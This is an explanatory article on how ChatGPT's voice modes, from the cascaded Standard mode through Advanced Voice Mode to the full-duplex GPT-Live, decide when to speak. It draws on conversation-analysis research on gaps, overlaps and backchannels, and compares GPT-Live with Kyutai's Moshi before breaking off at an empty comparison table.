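# Turn-taking in ChatGPT's GPT-Live voice mode

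## GPT-Live and the problem of taking turns in speech

GPT-Live is a family of voice models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began making it the default for ChatGPT Voice, the feature that lets people speak with the chatbot. The previous default, Advanced Voice Mode, had to wait for the user to stop speaking before it could reply. GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. *One model talks another one thinks* compares this to a telephone call and the older arrangement to a walkie-talkie.

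At launch, Go, Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-Live-1 by default, and people on the free plan got the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The company said more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, in conversation or by dictation. It has since opened the feature to eligible business, education and healthcare workspaces, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*.

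OpenAI advertised five behaviors. The model says "mhmm" or "got it" while the user is still talking, lets the user interrupt with a question, and waits when the user stops to think. It also slows down on request, the feature Engadget chose for its headline, *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. Finally, it is better at staying focused on the user's voice when there is traffic or other conversation in the background.

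### What a listener has to decide

Taking turns in speech depends mostly on judging, moment to moment, what the other person is doing. A listener has to judge whether the speaker has finished or is only pausing, and whether she wants a sign that someone is listening. A speaker has to judge whether a sound from the listener is an attempt to interrupt. Here is an invented exchange between two friends, with times in seconds.

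| Time | Who | Words | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0–2.4 | Ana | "I looked up the trains for Saturday, and the early one" | Ana has the floor |
| 1.7–2.0 | Ben | "Mhm" | Acknowledgment, in overlap |
| 2.4–3.3 | – | (silence) | Pause inside Ana's turn |
| 3.3–4.9 | Ana | "leaves at six. Can you make that?" | Ana ends her turn |
| 4.9–5.1 | – | (silence) | Gap between turns |
| 5.1–7.0 | Ben | "Six is fine, but my bike won't fit in the" | Ben's turn, unfinished |
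| 6.6–7.6 | Ana | "They take bikes now." | Interruption; Ben stops |

A turn is a stretch of speech by one person before another takes over, so Ana's first turn runs from 0.0 to 4.9 seconds, including the silence. During it she holds the floor, meaning the right to speak at that moment. *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) notes that the word "floor" comes from formal legislative debate. Ben's "mhm" is an acknowledgment, a short sound or phrase that shows attention without taking the floor. Linguists call it a backchannel. Ana's remark about bikes is an interruption, which is speech that starts while someone else holds the floor and is meant to take it. Overlap is the neutral term for two people speaking at once. The example has two overlaps, and only the second keeps a speaker from finishing a sentence.

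*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) distinguishes a pause, which is a silence within one speaker's turn, from a gap, which is a silence between two speakers. Ben cannot tell from 2.5 seconds of silence alone whether he is hearing a pause or a gap.

### The rules of conversation

The standard account of how people manage this dates from 1974, when Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, worked out a set of rules from tape recordings of everyday talk. Speakers, they observed, build turns out of units: a sentence, a clause, a phrase, sometimes a single word. A listener who hears a unit begin can usually tell roughly what it will take to complete it. The authors called this projection, and they called the point where a unit could be complete a transition-relevance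 place. At the first such place in a turn, three rules apply in order:

1. If the current speaker has selected the next one, for example by asking that person a question, the person selected has both the right and the obligation to speak.
2. If not, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue, and the rules apply again at the next possible completion.

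None of these rules uses silence as a signal. Ana is silent for almost a second after "the early one", but Ben has no opening because she hasn't completed a unit. "Can you make that?" completes a unit and selects Ben to speak next, so he comes in almost at once.

The rules also explain why people talk over each other. The first to start wins the turn, so two people will sometimes start together. A listener may also predict an ending that the speaker then extends. Levinson and Torreira cite a turn that seemed to end at "biscuits" but went on with "and cheese". Sacks and colleagues reasoned that such overlaps are brief because they occur just where the current speaker can or should stop anyway.

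Starkey Duncan proposed a rival account in the same period, in which the speaker controls the whole process and signals, for example with a drop in pitch, when the turn is free. Levinson and Torreira compare this to saying "over" on a two-way radio. They object that overlap would then occur only when somebody gave a signal by mistake or ignored one, and that overlap in recordings is too frequent and too regular in where it occurs for such errors to explain it.

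The researchers analysed 348 American telephone conversations lasting about 38 hours in total. One person was speaking 77% of the time, nobody 19.2% of the time, and both 3.8% of the time. Yet about 30% of the changes of speaker involved some overlap, most often of around a tenth of a second. In a random sample of 200 overlaps, 73% contained an acknowledgment or a brief word of agreement such as "yeah". A listener who treated every overlapping sound as an attempt to take a turn would often be wrong.

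### A gap of a fifth of a second

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) measured the time between yes/no questions and their answers in video recordings of natural conversation. It covered ten languages, from Japanese and English to languages of small indigenous communities. The average across all ten was 208 milliseconds. Japanese speakers were the fastest, averaging 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, averaging 469. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reproduces these two figures. English speakers averaged 236 milliseconds. In every language, the same factors were associated with faster answers, including confirming what the questioner had suggested and being looked at by the questioner.

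Some of the spread comes from the method, because the researchers counted nods as answers. Levinson's *Universal Properties of Interaction* (2025) attributes the Japanese figure partly to a habit of early nodding. Using only yes/no questions seems a less serious problem. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* notes that a comparison in Dutch found no significant difference in timing between answers to questions and a random sample of other changes of speaker. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* found a broadly similar distribution across all changes of speaker in a much larger set of American phone calls.

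An average gap of 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of one syllable, is typical, but the figure varies between samples. A later study of 24 languages, cited in the review *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of only 59 milliseconds. At the slow end, speakers of Garrwa, an Australian language, took an average of 750 milliseconds to answer a question, according to *Expanded transition spaces*, though that figure is based on 62 question-and-answer pairs and somewhat different methods.

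Two hundred milliseconds is too little time to think of something to say. In experiments where people name a picture as fast as they can, they take about 600 milliseconds to start speaking. Levinson and Torreira report one estimate of how that time is divided: 175 milliseconds to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, and 350 to assemble its sounds and prepare to articulate them. People take about 1,500 milliseconds to start a sentence describing a simple scene. If they reply in conversation after only 200, they must have begun preparing while the other person was still speaking.

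Sara Bögels and colleagues tested when people start preparing an answer by recording participants' brain activity during a quiz. The quizmaster asked questions in two versions, with the clue that gave the answer away either early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") or at the very end. Activity associated with producing speech appeared within half a second of the clue, wherever in the question it fell. A second group heard the same questions but only had to remember them, which let the researchers separate preparing an answer from understanding the question. Participants who got the early clue were therefore preparing a reply a second or more before the question ended.

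A listener who has prepared a reply has to hold it until the speaker is done, and both words and intonation help the listener judge when that will be. In one Dutch experiment, participants pressed a button when they expected a turn to end. Removing the pitch from the recordings did not hurt their accuracy, but masking the words did. A second experiment showed that intonation matters too. The researchers cut off questions like "So you're a student at Radboud University?" after "student", where the grammar is complete but the intonation does not yet signal an ending. People responded about 400 milliseconds after the sound stopped, apparently reacting to the silence. When the intonation did signal an ending on the last word, they responded after about 100 milliseconds.

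Mattias Heldner and Jens Edlund question whether listeners rely so heavily on prediction. In the recordings they studied, 41% to 45% of the intervals between speakers exceeded 200 milliseconds, and they argued that in those cases the listener might simply have reacted to the silence. Levinson and Torreira reply that this would usually take too long. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silences of up to 180 milliseconds, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognize that speech has stopped, and choosing between even two prepared responses takes another 350. The total is about 550 milliseconds, but in Heldner and Edlund's own data 70% to 82% of changes of speaker came within 500. Reacting to silence can therefore explain only a minority of replies. The two sides disagree less about whether listeners react to intonation just before the silence.

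The speed of a reply also carries meaning. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to precede an unwelcome answer, and listeners have learned to expect this. In one example from the literature, a telephone caller asked whether someone would be in his office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, said "Probably not" himself.

### What "mhm" does for the speaker

The linguist Victor Yngve named the backchannel in 1970. He described it as a channel on which the person with the turn receives short messages "without relinquishing the turn", and he thought it important for monitoring how well the communication was going. In his view, both people speak and listen throughout, though only one has the turn.

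Bavelas and colleagues tested whether these messages affect the speaker. In 63 face-to-face pairs of strangers, one person told the other about a close call. Listeners gave generic responses, such as a nod or "mhm", that would suit almost any story, and specific responses that fitted the moment, such as wincing or finishing the narrator's sentence. In some conditions, the experimenters distracted listeners from the content of the story. Those listeners responded less, and their specific responses declined most. The narrators, though not distracted themselves, told their stories worse, particularly at what should have been the dramatic ending.

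This is good evidence that speakers depend on their listeners, but it is weaker evidence for "mhm" in particular. The distraction took away the listeners' attention as well as the signs of it, and it reduced winces and gasps the most. The speakers could also see their listeners, unlike someone talking to a phone app. Bavelas and colleagues review older experiments that are closer to a voice-only conversation. Speakers giving instructions over an intercom used more words when the experimenters reduced the listener's feedback. In a similar task, speakers also used more words when the feedback arrived late, so an acknowledgment has to come at the right time to be useful.

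### Why silence is a poor guide for a machine

The simplest way to build a machine that takes turns is to have it wait for silence and then reply. Earlier ChatGPT voice modes worked this way, and OpenAI acknowledges that they could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn.

A machine that waits for silence replies more slowly than a person, who has usually prepared the reply before the gap begins. A longer silence also does not reliably mean that the turn is finished. Levinson and Torreira report that silences are on average about 140 milliseconds longer when the same speaker continues than when somebody else takes over. The 1974 rules predict this, since they let the current speaker continue only after others have passed up their chance. Any waiting time longer than the average pause before the same speaker continues will therefore also be longer than the average gap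 between speakers.

If such a machine took Ben's place and waited for half a second of silence, it would start talking at 2.9 seconds, while Ana is still looking for the rest of her sentence. If she finished her question anyway, it would answer at 5.4 seconds, whereas Ben answered at 5.1. With a one-second wait, the machine would let her finish but not reply until 5.9 seconds, late enough for a human listener to suspect reluctance. A wait of 0.2 seconds would make its answer as prompt as Ben's, but it would already have interrupted her at 2.6 seconds. No setting would both let Ana finish and answer as promptly as Ben did. Nor would any setting produce his "mhm" at 1.7 seconds, because Ana is speaking then and there is no silence to measure.

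## 2023 to June 2026: how earlier ChatGPT voice modes decided when to reply

OpenAI began offering ChatGPT's first voice mode to Plus subscribers in its phone apps on 25 September 2023. Subscribers had to turn it on in the settings, tap a headphone icon and choose one of five voices. Free users got it on 21 November, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI now calls this version Standard Voice Mode. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, began reaching users in 2024.

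The two produce replies in very different ways, but differ much less in how they decide when to start one. In both, the main model starts only after another part of the system has judged that the user's turn is over.

### Standard Voice Mode: three models in a row

Standard Voice Mode is a cascaded system, a chain of three models. The first transcribes the user's speech, the second, a large language model, writes a reply to the transcript, and the third reads the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gave the average delay as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. People in conversation usually answer in about a fifth of a second.

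Much of the delay came from the language model. The first and third models did the same job with GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4, so the extra 2.6 seconds with GPT-4 must be largely the additional time that GPT-4 needed. The three stages also ran in series, so their delays added up, according to *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an engineering article from OpenAI. OpenAI did not say when it started timing, so the averages may or may not include the silence that the system needed before it could treat the user's turn as over.

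The chain also loses information at each step. In the conversation about trains, Ana paused for almost a second after "the early one". A transcript would read "I looked up the trains for Saturday, and the early one leaves at six", without showing the pause or hinting at whether she minded getting up. The language model receives only that text. OpenAI listed tone, background noise and the presence of several speakers among the things that GPT-4 could not observe directly. Pace is also lost, because the words are the same whether the user rushes or hesitates. The later steps don't use the audio, and OpenAI still deletes the recording of a Standard conversation once transcription is complete, unless the user has agreed to share audio for training.

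The last step also loses information, because the third model receives the reply as plain text. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that the system could not laugh, sing or express emotion. The chain processes one completed turn at a time, so it has no good way to represent two people talking at once, as when a listener says "mhm" at a particular moment in someone else's turn.

### Advanced Voice Mode: one model behind a turn detector

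On 13 May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a single model trained on text, images and audio together. It took in the user's speech and produced the spoken reply, with no transcript in between. OpenAI said the model responded to audio in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, and described this as similar to a human's response time. That average is almost nine times as fast as the chain with GPT-3.5 and about seventeen times as fast as the one with GPT-4. Uberti and Malkani add that working directly on audio preserved details that transcription had lost.

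When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it released only the text and image features and promised paying users an early version of the new voice mode within weeks. By 19 November 2024, Advanced Voice Mode was available in the phone and desktop apps, and OpenAI began adding it to the ChatGPT website for paying users. Users on the free plan got a version that ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini.

Advanced Voice Mode is a turn-based voice model, which works in audio throughout but replies only to completed turns. A turn detector, which Uberti and Malkani describe as a tiny model, decided when a turn was complete. If it guessed too soon, the system cut the user off, and if it guessed too late, the reply felt sluggish. The much larger model could start work only after the detector guessed, and it received each turn as a separate block of audio.

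GPT-4o received the audio only after the detector had ended the turn, so it could not help decide whether the user had finished. A person who hears "Book a table for" knows that more is coming, and GPT-4o could probably have recognized this from the words and intonation. People also start preparing an answer while the other person is still talking, but the design prevented GPT-4o from doing so.

It also makes OpenAI's figure of 320 milliseconds hard to interpret. OpenAI did not say whether the figure includes the time the detector spent waiting for silence before the model could begin. If it did, the detector must have responded to less than a third of a second of silence, which is short enough to interrupt many ordinary pauses. More likely, the figure covers only the model's response time, and users had to wait for the detector as well.

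### What happens in a pause of 0.9 seconds

Suppose a user takes one second to say "Book a table for", pauses for 0.9 seconds to count the guests, and then takes 0.7 seconds to say "six people". The detector ends a turn after a fixed length of silence, called the silence threshold. The model starts to speak 0.3 seconds after the detector ends the turn, close to OpenAI's average for GPT-4o. The table gives times in seconds from the user's first word.

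| Event | Threshold of 0.5 s | Threshold of 1.2 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User stops after "Book a table for" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Detector ends the turn | 1.5 | (does not fire) |
| Model starts to reply | 1.8 | (no reply yet) |
| User says "six people" | 1.9–2.6, over the reply | 1.9–2.6 |
| Detector ends the turn | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Model replies to "six people" | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Wait after the user's last word | 0.8 | 1.5 |

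With the shorter threshold, the detector ends the user's turn halfway through the pause, and the model receives an unfinished sentence. The model might reasonably reply "For how many people?", but only the first tenth of a second plays before the user continues. If her voice stops the reply, "six people" becomes a separate turn. The model then has both fragments and may well combine them correctly, but the user has still heard the assistant start talking over her, and many people would stop or begin the sentence again.

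With the longer threshold, the pause is too short to trigger the detector, so the model gets the whole request in one piece. However, the user waits 1.5 seconds for an answer instead of 0.8. She waits the extra 0.7 seconds for every reply, even when she says only "yes", which adds up to fourteen seconds over a conversation with twenty replies. A pause of 1.3 seconds would still end her turn before she had finished.

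For any silence threshold *s* and model response time *m*, the user waits *s* + *m* after every turn. A pause longer than *s* splits her sentence in two, and a pause longer than *s* + *m* lets her hear the model begin. With *s* at 0.5 seconds and *m* at 0.3 seconds, a 0.7-second pause would have split the sentence without her hearing anything, provided that her voice cancelled the reply before it started. A faster model shortens the wait but makes more of the detector's mistakes audible. With the slow chain of 2023, a user who paused for a second had often resumed long before any reply was ready.

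### The settings OpenAI gives developers

OpenAI has not published the silence threshold or any other setting that ChatGPT's turn detector used. It does document turn detection in its Realtime API, which other companies use to build voice applications on OpenAI's models. The documented settings are evidence of how OpenAI approached the problem, but ChatGPT may have used different values or a different detector.

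The API's default method uses voice activity detection, software that marks where speech starts and stops in audio. The method divides the audio wherever it finds a long enough silence, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)*. *Client Secrets*, part of OpenAI's API reference, gives the settings and their defaults. The last row of the table covers a second method, semantic detection.

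| Setting | Default | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence duration | 500 milliseconds | How much silence ends the user's turn |
| Activation threshold | 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 | How loud a sound must be to count as speech |
| Prefix padding | 300 milliseconds | How much audio from before the detected start goes to the model |
| Eagerness | Medium | Longest wait under semantic detection: 8 seconds on low, 4 on medium, 2 on high |

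The first column of the restaurant example uses the default of 500 milliseconds. OpenAI warns in the manual that with shorter values the model "may jump in on short pauses from the user", but the example shows that this can also happen at the default. Two other settings are on by default. One makes the model reply whenever the detector detects that speech has stopped, and the other cancels a reply whenever it detects that speech has started. A developer can also turn detection off, but then the application has to tell the model when to answer, for instance when the user releases a button.

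Semantic detection tries to avoid the trade-off by considering what the user has said. A small model called a classifier estimates the probability that the user has finished, and the API waits longer if that probability is low. OpenAI's example of a low score is a user who trails off with "uhhm". If the probability is high, the API does not need to wait.

"Book a table for" should also get a low score because the sentence is unfinished. On the medium set, the API could then wait up to four seconds, so the user could continue after 0.9 seconds without being interrupted. "Six people" completes the request, so the model could answer almost at once. In this example, semantic detection works better than either fixed threshold because it can wait longer than the longer one during the pause and reply sooner than the shorter one at the end. This is closer to how human listeners predict the end of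 a turn.

Semantic detection makes different mistakes from silence detection. "Book a table" is a complete sentence, but a user might pause after it and then add "for six people, by the window". The classifier could reasonably treat the turn as finished at the pause, and the API might then answer sooner than it would after a fixed half-second of silence. Human listeners make this mistake too. The API can also wait too long when a user trails off because she wants help finding a word. OpenAI acknowledges that semantic detection can be slower overall, and the API still uses silence detection by default.

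Developers reported mixed results. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Semantic VAD*, one developer called the method a significant improvement over the default in a voice assistant app but wanted a setting more patient than "low". Several people testing the app had felt cut off mid-thought, mostly during long or complicated answers. Since the low setting allows waits of up to eight seconds, and few thinking pauses last that long, the classifier had probably labeled their unfinished turns as complete. In another post, *Realtime semantic VAD not working*, a developer could find no difference between the two methods. The model replied during mid-sentence pauses and even after a drawn-out "ummmm", the example OpenAI uses to explain the feature. These posts show that semantic detection could fail, but not how often, because they come from people who had run into trouble.

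### Complaints and the update of March 2025

ChatGPT users also had trouble with being interrupted when they paused. Techzim's *ChatGPT’s Voice Mode Update* (2025), written by a regular user of Advanced Voice Mode, warned that "you had better not take a second to breathe" because the model would treat the breath as the end of the turn. Sometimes it started answering mid-sentence. The writer found this far more annoying from a machine than from a person. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says its AI voice assistant is now better to chat with* described interruptions at a pause or a deep breath as a frequent problem with AI voice assistants in general.

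A breath in mid-sentence can easily last half a second. The complaints are therefore consistent with a detector that measured silence and used a fairly short threshold, though the exact threshold can't be determined from them. None of these accounts includes a count of the interruptions.

OpenAI responded on 24 March 2025 with an update to Advanced Voice Mode that was supposed to make it interrupt less when the user paused. Gülen (2025), in *ChatGPT just got way less interrupt-y*, reported it as a fix for a common complaint. The update went to all users. For paying users, it also changed the voice mode's personality, which OpenAI described as "more engaging, direct, and concise" in the announcement reproduced by iClarified's *ChatGPT Voice Mode Now Interrupts You Less [Video]* (2025).

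OpenAI researcher Manuka Stratta demonstrated the new version in a video. Coombes reports in *ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode just got a free upgrade* that Stratta paused in places where it made no sense to, and the model let her finish before it spoke. Stratta said users would no longer need to fill every silence to keep the model from speaking.

The announcement didn't explain how OpenAI had achieved this. The simplest way would have been to require a longer silence before replying, but that would have slowed every reply. A detector that considered the user's words could have avoided most of that delay. Without figures for interruptions and response times before and after the update, nobody outside the company could tell which method it used or how much the update helped. A demonstration by OpenAI's staff shows only that the new version could wait through some pauses.

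OpenAI still listed the problem as a weakness of Advanced Voice Mode when it launched GPT-Live more than a year later. The company's release notes mention no further work on turn-taking in between. In June 2025 paying users got more natural intonation, including more realistic pauses and emphasis in the model's own speech. That November OpenAI moved voice conversations into the ordinary chat window, and in early 2026 it worked on following instructions and searching the web. But the notes are incomplete. They have no entry for the March 2025 update and mention it only in passing, in June.

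### New models for developers, the same way of taking turns

Developers got new voice models faster than ChatGPT did. OpenAI's first preview models for the Realtime API date from October 2024. Next came gpt-realtime, in a version dated 28 August 2025, followed by smaller and newer variants. The programmer Simon Willison picked out three improvements from OpenAI's list for gpt-realtime, none of which concerned when to speak: it followed instructions better, accepted images and could connect to outside tools.

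OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* describes an idle timeout, added to the API in this period, that let the model take a turn the user had not offered. It was meant for settings such as phone calls, where a long silence from the user would be strange. Developers can set the timeout to between 5 and 30 seconds, counted from when the model's last reply finishes playing. If the user stays silent for that long, the model speaks again to prompt them, much as a person might ask "Are you still there?". The decision to speak still depended on a timer, and the feature works only with silence-based detection.

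GPT-Realtime-2 reached developers in May 2026 and was still OpenAI's main voice option for them when GPT-Live launched in July, according to *One model talks another one thinks*. It added reasoning, with an adjustable effort setting. Developers can use silence detection, semantic detection or manual control for turn-taking, the same options as for its predecessors, according to the reference manual.

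The new model could therefore have the same problems as earlier ones. In *Gpt-realtime-2 + LiveKit*, a discussion on the forum of voice software maker LiveKit, a developer still could not get good results after raising the activation threshold to 0.8 and the silence duration to 700 milliseconds. The reply was that silence-based detection responds to any speech-like sound, so a listener's "ok" or "uh-huh" stops the model whatever the threshold. It recommended semantic detection, which takes the words into account. That may not help much, because OpenAI documents the semantic classifier as a way to judge when a user has finished, and in both modes detecting the start of speech cancels a reply.

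These models also seem to have had little direct effect on ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* reported that in November 2025, three months after the date on gpt-realtime, paying users' voice conversations still started with GPT-4o and switched to GPT-4o mini when their allowance ran out. Free users started with GPT-4o mini. By then, ChatGPT's text chats had moved to GPT-5.1.

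### The five behaviors before GPT-Live

Of the five behaviors that OpenAI advertised for GPT-Live, saying "mhmm" while the user talks was the only one the earlier modes could not do at all. Both modes could produce sound only after the detector had ended the user's turn. Advanced Voice Mode could say "mhmm", but only as a reply after the silence threshold had passed. A user's own "mhmm" could also interrupt the assistant, because a system that stops for any detected speech will stop for an acknowledgment. Acknowledgments are common enough that such a system would often have stopped when the user wanted it to continue.

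Users could already interrupt the model. TechSpot reported that GPT-4o paused when the presenter started talking over it at the May 2024 demonstration. Usually, when the detector picks up speech, the software shuts off the model's output. *GPT-4.5 Goes Big, Claude 3.7 Reasons, Alexa+ Goes Agentic*, an issue of the newsletter The Batch, calls this a limited form of interruption, because the user may have to keep trying for a while before the system detects the attempt. In *How can I increase the interruption sensitivity of the Realtime model?*, a developer using gpt-realtime-mini on an Android phone complained that the model sometimes could not be stopped at all. Another developer had no such trouble with a mobile app, and the first eventually suspected that the phone was the problem.

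OpenAI's descriptions of Standard Voice Mode do not mention interruption by voice. Advanced Voice Mode allowed it, but interrupting only made the model stop. The model did not take in new audio while it spoke, so it could not keep talking while working out whether a sound was an objection, a question or a cough.

Users could pause to think without being interrupted as long as the pause was shorter than whatever threshold ChatGPT used, and interruptions became somewhat less likely after March 2025. It was harder for a turn-based system to stay quiet until called on. The detector triggered a reply at every long pause, so the model could do little more to comply than keep that reply very short, such as "Take your time". Developers using the API could avoid this by switching off automatic replies, but ChatGPT users had no such control over the detector.

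ChatGPT's Voice could already slow down on request before GPT-Live. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI announced that Voice would adapt its speed, tone and length of answer to paying users' instructions. Developers using the API can also set an exact speed, from a quarter of the normal rate to one and a half times. The API applies this setting to the finished audio and accepts a new value only between turns, so it cannot slow down a reply that has already started. The model can instead be told to talk more slowly. OpenAI does not say which method ChatGPT used.

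Background noise caused trouble mainly because the detector had to process it before the model did. GPT-4o could take in a whole recording and distinguish a user from the television behind her at least some of the time, which the transcript-based chain could not. A detector that relies on volume has much less information. It may register a slammed door as a very short turn and the quiet afterward as the end of that turn, so the model replies when nobody has spoken. Steady chatter can prevent the detector from registering a silence, so the model doesn't reply when the user has finished.

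The Batch adds that the kind of noise matters as much as its loudness. Voice activity detection usually looks for human speech, so it works better in a noisy car than in a busy café, where it has trouble distinguishing the user from someone at the next table. As partial remedies, the API lets developers raise the activation threshold, so that only louder sounds count as speech, or filter the audio before it reaches the detector, with one type of filter for headphones and another for laptops and conference rooms. Raising the threshold may also make the detector miss a user who speaks softly. Filtering avoids that problem, but separating the user's voice from other voices is harder than removing engine noise.

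## July 2026: how GPT-Live decides when to speak

In GPT-Live, the voice model decides when to speak. Uberti and Malkani write that OpenAI removed the turn detector, a separate component that declares the user's turn over, from the audio path. Audio streams into the model throughout the conversation, including during the user's pauses and the model's own speech, and the model's audio streams out at the same time.

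At launch, OpenAI said GPT-Live makes this decision "many times per second". Each time, it can talk, stay quiet and listen, stop for a moment, cut in on the user or call on a tool. The model can keep listening and reconsider a fraction of a second later, when it has slightly more audio. It can also use the speaker's words and intonation and the earlier conversation to decide.

GPT-Live uses the same model for incoming and outgoing audio, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes it as reasoning over the two together. This helps because the meaning of a short sound depends on what the other speaker is saying. For example, a user who says "yeah" after the assistant asks a question is answering it, while one who says it during an explanation is probably just acknowledging it.

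Developers who use GPT-Live in their own products no longer mark the end of a user's turn. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* tells them to remove the code that did so and to stream audio continuously. The session settings in *Managing GPT-Live sessions* include no silence threshold. Developers influence the timing through written instructions, which the model may not follow. For example, a company can instruct its telephone assistant to speak first and greet the caller, but OpenAI warns that the model may reword the greeting, add to it or remain silent. OpenAI recommends using a recording if the greeting must always play.

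### Moshi, a full-duplex model with published internals

OpenAI has not published how GPT-Live works internally. *One model talks another one thinks* lists architecture, parameter counts, training data and latency among the details OpenAI left out. Moshi, an older model, shows one way to build such a system. Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, released it in 2024 with its code and a long technical paper. In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) call it the first real-time full-duplex spoken large language model.

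Moshi divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 frames per second. A component called Mimi converts the sound in each frame into eight tokens, each with 2,048 possible values. Moshi processes two audio streams in parallel, one for the user and one for itself. It also has a text stream of the words it is saying. Each frame therefore has 17 tokens: eight for the user's audio, eight for Moshi's audio and one for Moshi's text.

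In every frame, the user's microphone supplies eight of the tokens and Moshi generates the other nine. If *u*ₜ stands for the user's tokens in frame *t* and *y*ₜ for Moshi's, the model draws its output from the probability distribution

*p*(*y*ₜ | *u*₁, …, *u*ₜ₋₁, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

What Moshi does next depends on everything both sides have done so far. The formula doesn't represent turns, so Moshi doesn't need a detector to mark where one ends.

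While the user speaks and Moshi is quiet, the model still generates eight audio tokens per frame, which decode into near silence. It also fills the text stream with padding, a token that stands for no word. Just before a word begins, Moshi normally generates a different token that marks the end of the padding. Défossez and colleagues found that forcing this token makes Moshi start talking immediately, and *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) attributes the effect to how the researchers arranged the training data. Moshi therefore stays quiet by generating padding frame after frame, until it generates the single token that starts its speech.

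Moshi's theoretical latency is 160 milliseconds, because the model must receive a full frame of sound before processing it and generates the fine acoustic detail of its own voice one frame behind the rest. In practice, the latency is about 200 milliseconds. This is the shortest time in which the user's speech can affect Moshi's, and it doesn't include any fixed wait for silence. Moshi can stay quiet for much longer, or begin speaking before the user has finished.

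The frame length also sets a deadline, since the model has to finish each frame before the next one arrives. Generating the audio tokens one at a time would take 100 steps per second, which Défossez and colleagues considered too many for live use. Moshi's large network therefore runs only once per frame, and a much smaller network generates the individual tokens.

### Where the timing comes from

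Moshi learned from recordings when to speak. Kyutai first trained it on 7 million hours of audio, mostly English speech, with all the speakers mixed into one stream. The researchers then used software that identifies speakers to split such recordings into two streams. Unlike real conversation, these streams never overlapped, and each was perfectly silent when its speaker wasn't talking. The researchers next used the Fisher collection, 2,000 hours of telephone conversations with each caller on a separate channel, which preserves what one person does while the other is talking.

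The last stage taught Moshi to behave like an assistant, using more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation. In their prompts for these scripts, the researchers asked for short turns and "some backchanneling". They also added background noise, silences of up to 30 seconds, and a quiet, delayed copy of Moshi's voice on the user's side. The copy imitates a microphone picking up the loudspeaker. A full-duplex model has to learn to ignore that echo, or it may treat its own voice as an interruption.

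OpenAI has said much less about how GPT-Live learned its timing. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) mentions public data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, but does not identify the recordings used to train the model to take turns.

Moshi's timing was still unreliable after training on real conversation. Slides from Kyutai's talk *Moshi* list three remaining problems: the model replies too quickly, stays silent or misses the point. A turn detector also makes the first two errors, but the developer can correct them by changing a threshold. Without a detector, the developer has to change the training or the instructions.

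Later models have kept the general approach. In January 2026 Nvidia released PersonaPlex, which builds on Moshi and adds control over the assistant's voice and role. Thinking Machines Lab's TML-Interaction-Small, also from 2026, alternates between processing input and generating output in 200-millisecond chunks. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* reports the lab's figure of 0.40 seconds for turn-taking latency, compared with 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's turn-based GPT-Realtime-2 on its minimal setting. Researchers still build on Moshi, for instance in *RetroThinker* (2026).

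### The restaurant booking, frame by frame

The table below illustrates how a full-duplex model could handle the earlier request, in which the user pauses for 0.9 seconds between "Book a table for" and "six people". It uses Moshi's 80-millisecond frames and practical latency of 200 milliseconds, and assumes that the model judges correctly throughout.

| Time in seconds | User | Number of frames | Model |
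| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0–1.0 | "Book a table for" | About 12 | Keeps listening |
| 1.0–1.9 | (silence) | About 11 | Keeps listening, because the sentence is unfinished |
| 1.9–2.6 | "six people" | About 9 | Keeps listening |
| 2.6–2.8 | (silence) | 2 or 3 | Chooses to speak |
| From 2.8 | (silence) | | Says "For six, let me see what's free" and calls a tool |

With the API's default threshold, a turn detector would have ended the user's turn at 1.5 seconds. The model handles that moment like the ones before it. It receives another frame of silence after the same unfinished sentence, so it generates another frame of silence. It could also say "mhm" without ending the user's turn.

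The reply starts 0.2 seconds after the user's last word, compared with 0.8 and 1.5 seconds for the two thresholds in the earlier example. The model replies sooner because it does not wait for a fixed length of silence and because, like a human listener, it has already processed almost everything the user said by the time she stops.

Deciding so often also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it has the same small probability *p* of wrongly starting to speak in each frame of a pause, the probability that it stays quiet for *n* frames is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the model speaks too soon in about 10% of pauses that last 0.9 seconds and about 31% of pauses that last three seconds. To keep the error rate for three-second pauses below 5%, *p* would have to be under 0.14%. In a real model the probability changes from frame to frame, but the calculation shows why long thinking pauses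 are difficult even without a silence threshold. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (2026) studies false starts of this kind.

Like a person, a full-duplex model can still mistake a pause after a complete sentence, such as "Book a table", for the end of the user's turn. But it keeps processing the user's speech while it talks, so if the user goes on, it can stop and use the new words.

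### How far the comparison with Moshi goes

| Feature | Moshi | GPT-Live |
| --- | --- | --- |
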